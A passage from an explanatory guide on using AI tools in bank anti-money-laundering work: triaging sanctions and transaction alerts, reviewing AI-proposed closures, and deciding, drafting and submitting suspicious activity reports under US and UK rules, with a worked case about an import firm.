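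For sanctions alerts, code should therefore compare the dates and close the alerts where they clearly conflict, under a policy that the process owner has signed. This is routing, but by a rule that anyone can check. A person should decide every alert that depends on the name. The model can propose a clearance and show the two names side by side, which makes this step recommendation plus review. If the model proposes escalation, the alert can go straight to second-line review.

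In Huyut's data, this would leave people to check the listed persons and 298 innocent customers, instead of 1,653. It would save less work than letting Gemma close alerts, but no listed person would be cleared by a model alone. The reviewers need to know how names change between languages, or they will add little to the model's assessment. They also need the current list for each country on screen, given what happened at Bank of Scotland.

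Randomly sampling cleared sanctions alerts is a poor way to find true matches that were wrongly cleared. Suppose a bank has 50,000 sanctions alerts a year, 20 of them true matches, and wrongly clears 2% of the true matches. That is one miss every two and a half years, and even a sample of thousands of alerts would almost certainly not include it. The bank should instead plant test cases, made by altering the names of listed people, in both the reviewers' queue and the data that the screening software searches. As Huyut's bug shows, it should first check the test cases by running a rule that should get every one right.

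For transaction alerts, a combination like the one in the 10,000-alert example makes more sense. The law tolerates some misses, so a router can close low-scoring alerts as long as the process owner can defend the cut-off and keeps testing alerts below it. Analysts should judge the doubtful closures with a copilot, since the AI's account may omit the evidence that matters.

### A review plan for closures

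Closed alerts need most of the review effort because escalated ones already get a second look. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) even advises US firms to discuss most possible sanctions matches with the agency before blocking a transaction.

A wrong closure can also prevent later alerts. Banks keep lists of customers they have cleared so the software stops flagging them. OFAC's *False Hit Lists Guidance* calls these lists legitimate but recommends a fresh review when a similar name joins the sanctions list or the customer's details change. U.S. Bank's 90-day setting also suppressed later alerts, but with no exception for such changes.

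People close alerts wrongly too, so adding a reviewer isn't enough. In 2011, a U.S. Bank analyst looked into an alert on an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, a payday lender later convicted of money laundering. The analyst sent the branch a list of questions, but an employee there was reluctant to put them to such a valuable customer, and the analyst passed them to another division. With a 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert before that division had replied. The reply came on 7 June, the day after the analyst had redirected the questions, and did not explain the cash withdrawals. A bank's software should not let an analyst close an alert while an important question is unanswered, and the question should go to someone who doesn't depend on the customer's business.

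Reviewing closures takes time, which a bank can find by reducing needless escalations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts deserve escalation and the April study's scores hold. The rules escalate 433 alerts, and at 30 minutes each these take investigators about 217 hours. The full system escalates 142, which take 71 hours. It proposes closing the other 858, of which 25 are wrong. The bank could spend most of the difference on those closures:

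| What people review | Alerts | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed escalations, sent straight to an investigator | 142 | 30 | 71 |
| Closures nearest the cut-off, judged with a copilot and no proposed outcome | 200 | 20 | 67 |
| Closures that lack a record important to that type of alert | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| A random sample of the other closures, fully investigated | 30 | 60 | 30 |
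| Seeded wrong closures | 20 | 20 | 7 |

The total is about 205 hours, slightly less than with the rules, and almost two-thirds of it is spent on closures. If the 260 closures chosen for their score or a missing record include 15 of the 25 wrong ones, and analysts catch 12 of those, the bank misses 13 alerts instead of the 22 it misses with the rules. If the selection is no better than chance, analysts catch about six and the bank misses 19. Neither count of missed alerts includes investigators' mistakes on escalated alerts.

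The random sample will rarely find an error in any one batch of 1,000. Over 50,000 alerts a year, it would cover 1,500 closures, including about 25 wrong ones if the selection works as hoped, which is enough for the process owner to estimate roughly how many wrong closures are getting through. This works only if the bank keeps a proper record of each closure. The records will also be useful to examiners, who sample decisions not to file under FFIEC's procedures.

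Under this plan, some honest customers may have a payment on hold while an investigator reviews their case. The first-line analysts no longer filter the AI's escalations, so an investigator has to clear the 67 needless ones. The bank should set a time limit for that review and move staff back to escalations if the queue grows.

The import firm's alert scored 14, too far below the cut-off of 20 to be among the 200 closures nearest to it. But the alert concerns cash and the AI did not search the branch notes, which under this plan is enough to send it to an analyst. The analyst has half an hour, enough time to ring the branch.

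## Apply the choice to filing suspicious activity reports

When an alert reaches an investigator, the bank has to decide whether it suspects a crime. If it does, somebody writes a report and sends it to the authorities. Deciding, writing and submitting need different amounts of judgement, though banks tend to call all three "filing" and vendors sell tools that cover all three.

| Act | What can go wrong | Suitable design | Who answers for it |
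|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether there is suspicion | A needless report, or silence about a real crime | Copilot, with no proposed outcome and no draft report | The investigator or officer who decides |
| Writing the report | Wrong, missing or invented facts | Copilot: the AI drafts after the decision, and a person checks the draft | The investigator |
| Submitting it | A late, incomplete or duplicate report | Ordinary software, after a person approves the final text | The process owner |

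Drafts from systems like Co-Investigator AI can act as recommendations to file, so the software should withhold the draft until someone has recorded a decision and the reasons for it. A copilot is usually practical here because a bank investigates far fewer cases than it has alerts, and each investigation already takes hours.

Submission can't be undone, so a person should approve the final text. The remaining steps require no judgment, so software can check that the required fields are filled in, send the report and warn someone if the deadline is close.

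### Does the law require a person to suspect?

The US filing rule, set out in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, begins "Every bank shall file" and names no individual. It applies to transactions of at least $5,000 in total if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or someone is disguising where it came from;
- someone designed the transactions to evade reporting requirements;
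- the transactions have no apparent lawful purpose or are unusual for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation "after examining the available facts".

These words do not require a human to form the suspicion or examine the facts. But "has reason to suspect" seems to cover even a bank where nobody suspected anything. If a router had closed the import firm's alert, the bank would still have had the teller's note in its branch system, and could hardly defend itself by saying that no employee had connected the note with the deposits.

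The U.S. Code lets the Treasury require reports from a bank and its directors, officers, employees and agents, but the filing rule puts the duty only on the bank. Individuals can still face penalties for running a bad process, as the former U.S. Bank executive did.

UK law depends much more on what a particular person thinks. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, staff who suspect money laundering report it to the firm's nominated officer, who must tell the National Crime Agency "as soon as is practicable" if the officer "knows or suspects", or has reasonable grounds to. An officer who fails to do so can go to prison for up to five years. Software can't form the suspicion for the officer, because the Court of Appeal held in 2006 that to suspect something, a person must think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility of it.

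The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 also require the officer to consider each internal report in the light of relevant information available to the firm, which would include branch notes. A UK bank whose copilot doesn't search those notes puts its nominated officer at personal legal risk, so the officer should help decide which records the copilot searches.

### Deadlines and secrecy

The US filing deadline is 30 days from "initial detection", or 60 without a suspect. Civic Research Institute's *FinCEN Elaborates on 30-Day Filing Requirement* (2006) quotes FinCEN's explanation that initial detection doesn't mean "the moment a transaction is highlighted for review". BankersOnline's *Date of "Initial Detection" and the 30-Day SAR Clock* gives the example of an import/export customer whose business is too complex for the first reviewer to judge. The 30 days start when an investigator, after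 ten days of research, concludes that the activity has no apparent business purpose.

That explanation predates systems that can write a reasoned case for filing within minutes of an alert. An examiner might argue that the bank has reason to suspect from the day the system writes that case, even if nobody opens it for three weeks. A cautious bank would count the filing deadline from when a person or a system first set out facts that support a report.

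The rule also requires the bank to telephone law enforcement at once about violations that need immediate attention, such as ongoing money laundering. Software that speeds up drafting the report does not meet this requirement.

A bank must not reveal that a report exists. In the US, the ban covers the bank's directors, officers, employees, agents and contractors, so it affects who can see the AI's work as well as the finished report. A draft narrative reveals the report just as the filed version does. A customer-service chatbot could also reveal it if the chatbot reads the case file before explaining why a payment is late. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that existing rules also generally prevent banks from sharing these reports with staff outside the United States, which limits where a bank can put its reviewers.

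The secrecy of suspicious activity reports doesn't stop an investigator from asking the customer questions. In a joint statement issued on 2 September, US regulators confirmed that banks may ask customers about the purpose of a transaction or the source of their money (summarised in Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). An investigator can therefore learn things that the AI can't get from the bank's records.

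### FinCEN's 2026 proposal

On 7 April 2026, FinCEN proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programmes, which comprise the policies, controls, testing and training that surround individual decisions. When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider whether it uses "innovative tools such as artificial intelligence that demonstrate the effectiveness" of its programme. For this to count in its favour, a bank would need evidence such as results from seeded cases and sampled decisions, not just a vendor's marketing material.

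Under the proposal, if a bank has designed its programme properly, FinCEN generally wouldn't take enforcement action unless the bank had a significant or systemic failure in running it. Federal banking regulators would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant supervisory action. The bank would also have to name a US-based compliance officer responsible for the programme day to day, a role close to the process owner's.

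FinCEN doesn't appear to have finalized the rule. Morrison Foerster's review of 26 October still describes it and the banking regulators' matching versions as proposals, and the Federal Reserve only published its own in July. JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) reports a target of 12 months between a final rule and implementation, so banks probably wouldn't have to follow the rule before late 2027.

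The proposal also leaves the duty to report unchanged. K2 Integrity, a consultancy, lists changes to suspicious activity reporting among the reforms the proposal doesn't cover. A bank that adopts AI would get some credit if it came under investigation, but it would still have to file the same reports.

### Automated filing of simple reports

The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 already requires the Treasury's FinCEN to set up "streamlined, including automated, processes" for filing "noncomplex categories of reports", as long as the reports remain just as useful to law enforcement. In setting standards for these processes, the Treasury must consider structured transactions and transfers with little or no apparent economic purpose.

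Little seems to have come of this. FinCEN's *The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020*, a web page listing its work under the Act, has no entry for automated filing. This is weak evidence because the page appears incomplete; a copy from April 2026 also omits that month's proposal. FinCEN has tried to reduce the reporting work in other ways. In October 2025, it and the banking regulators answered common questions about structuring reports, reviews of continuing activity and decisions not to file. FinCEN (2025) quoted a Treasury official's aim to "de-prioritize low-value activity".

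Code can easily find a structuring pattern such as eleven deposits just under $10,000. But the filing rule covers transactions "designed to evade" a requirement, and a list of deposits doesn't show why someone made them. Often, a bank only knows that a case was simple after somebody has investigated it. An automated system would have treated the import firm's case as simple, reporting the cash and leaving out what the teller saw.

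Reports of cash transactions above $10,000 are much better suited to automation because they depend on an amount rather than on suspicion. US firms filed 21.5 million of them in the 2025 fiscal year. If FinCEN opens an automated channel for suspicious activity reports, a bank could submit reports through it and still have a person decide whether to file.

### Why cheaper drafting can produce worse reporting

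A bank risks more by failing to file than by filing needlessly. The US filing rule allows voluntary reports, and the law protects the bank from being sued by the customer over a report, but nothing comparable protects a bank that fails to file when it should. In August 2026, FinCEN fined the broker UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act. In the UK, the nominated officer's personal liability also encourages filing.

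Suppose that finishing and filing a report costs a bank $800 in staff time, and that failing to file one it should have filed costs $40,000 on average in penalties and remedial work. A bank that considers only its own costs will file whenever there is more than a 2% chance that an examiner would later say it should have. If an AI tool cuts the cost of a report to $80, the threshold falls to 0.2%. Among reports that just meet the threshold, the number of needless reports for each necessary one then rises from 49 to 499.

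The bank doesn't bear most of the consequences. Innocent customers unknowingly end up in a database that the authorities search millions of times a year.

This fear of penalties is partly exaggerated. The largest penalties are for broken processes, as at U.S. Bank, and examiners are supposed to tolerate reasonable decisions not to file. If FinCEN's proposal takes effect, its focus on systemic failures should weaken the incentive further. But this won't reassure investigators if their managers question only decisions not to file.

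US firms submitted 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The figures don't show how much AI contributed, if anything. A bank can use blind second reviews to check how an AI tool affects its own filings. If filings jump after the tool is introduced and second investigators agree with a smaller share of them, the tool has probably lowered the bank's threshold for filing.

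### How many reports do the authorities use?

Nobody seems to publish the share of reports that help an investigation. FinCEN's figures mostly show the share of investigations that are linked to reports. In 88.6% of the criminal cases the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had at least one associated Bank Secrecy Act filing. That could be true even if investigators never looked at 99% of all reports. Only 11.7% of the IRS's investigations began with such a filing, and about nine-tenths of those began with a suspicious activity report.

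FinCEN also counts the year's reports that include subjects of FBI investigations. The counts for the five programmes it lists add up to about 20,100, or 0.4% of the reports filed. This doesn't measure use either, since it leaves out every other agency and an agent may never have read a report that names a suspect. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey of 2017 data, banks that tracked follow-up by law enforcement said it occurred on a median of 4% of their reports, but the authorities can use a report without contacting the bank.

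Of about 1,400 people who answered FinCEN's survey, 90% said the data helped them identify new leads. The respondents were existing users of the database, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

Even minor reports may be worth filing. Agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches in the year, mostly through their own systems, so a report can be useful even if nobody reads it when it arrives. The 37 successful prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's annual awards drew on 16,172 filings, an average of 437 each, and some of those filings probably looked trivial to the banks that sent them. However, these prosecutions are hardly typical, and a search finds a minor report only if the names, accounts and dates are right. This is a reason to spend the time AI saves on checking those details.

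Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain't Exactly Clear* (2026) points out that a bank controls the quality of its reporting but not whether law enforcement uses a report well. The bank should therefore judge its investigators on whether the evidence supported each decision, not on how many reports led to a case.

### Decisions not to file

Once an investigator decides not to file, usually no one considers the case again. A filed report goes to authorities who can compare it with reports from other banks. If the decision not to file is wrong, the authorities never see the case, and the next analyst who gets an alert on that customer may be reassured by the earlier investigation.

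US banks don't have to record these decisions. If they do, their notes need only be as detailed as their own policies require, according to an October 2025 FinCEN answer reproduced in America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*. FinCEN was trying to reduce paperwork, and two lines are enough for a customer who has plainly inherited a house.

But a bank that keeps no record can't test these decisions, and examiners may sample them anyway. A UK nominated officer accused of ignoring a suspicion would badly need notes made at the time. The record should include the innocent explanation, the document that supports it, any search that failed and the person who decided. It should also list what would reopen the question, such as more cash than the explanation allows for.

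Drafting tools can make filing a report easier than closing a case without one, so analysts should enter the same kind of short reasons on the form, whether or not they file, before any draft appears. Blind second reviews should cover both filed and unfiled cases.

### The import firm, from alert to report

On Tuesday 2 March 2027, the analyst reviewing the import firm's alert calls the branch, hears about the three people with the cash, and escalates. The bank counts its 30 days from that call, so the report is due by 1 April.

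An investigator opens the case in a copilot, which shows the eleven deposits, the wires, the onboarding statements and the branch note, but no score or verdict. Under the bank's rules, someone outside the branch asks the firm about the cash. The owner says the firm now sells at weekend markets and that its insurer won't cover more than $10,000 in cash. The investigator asks for the policy, which covers up to $25,000. The account shows no payments for market stalls and no income from card sales, and the wires went to a company the firm had never paid before.

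On 10 March, the investigator writes that the firm appears to be avoiding the cash report and that its explanation doesn't fit the records. The bank's compliance officer reads the evidence, including the owner's explanation, and decides to file. Because the deposits and wires are continuing, the officer also calls law enforcement that day.

The AI produces a draft only at this point. Code has inserted the total of $98,400 from the transaction records. The draft describes the depositors as "three employees", but the teller noted only that they were three people, so the investigator corrects it. The investigator also adds the owner's explanation, which the draft left out, and the policy's actual limit, so that readers can weigh both. The officer approves the final text on 15 March, and the software submits it.

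| Act | Who decides | Checks against source records | What the bank keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | The compliance officer, after the investigator's written view | Deposits and wires in the payment system, the teller's note, the insurance policy | Both people's dated reasons, the records they opened, and any failed searches |
| Writing | The investigator, who signs off the facts | Every amount, date and name, and every statement about what someone said or did | The AI's draft, the model version and the investigator's edits |
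| Submitting | The officer approves the text; the process owner answers for the software | The firm's details against its onboarding file, and the case number against the list of seeded cases | The filed report, its supporting documents and the authorities' acknowledgement |

The bank must keep the report and its supporting documents for five years from filing. It should restrict access to the drafts as tightly as access to the report.

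The officer could reasonably have decided not to file, using the same evidence page, if the firm had produced market contracts, a policy with a $10,000 limit, and invoices for the wires, and if the three depositors had turned out to be its stallholders. The officer would have recorded those documents and the expected weekly takings, so an analyst who saw $60,000 in cash the following month would know the explanation no longer fitted.
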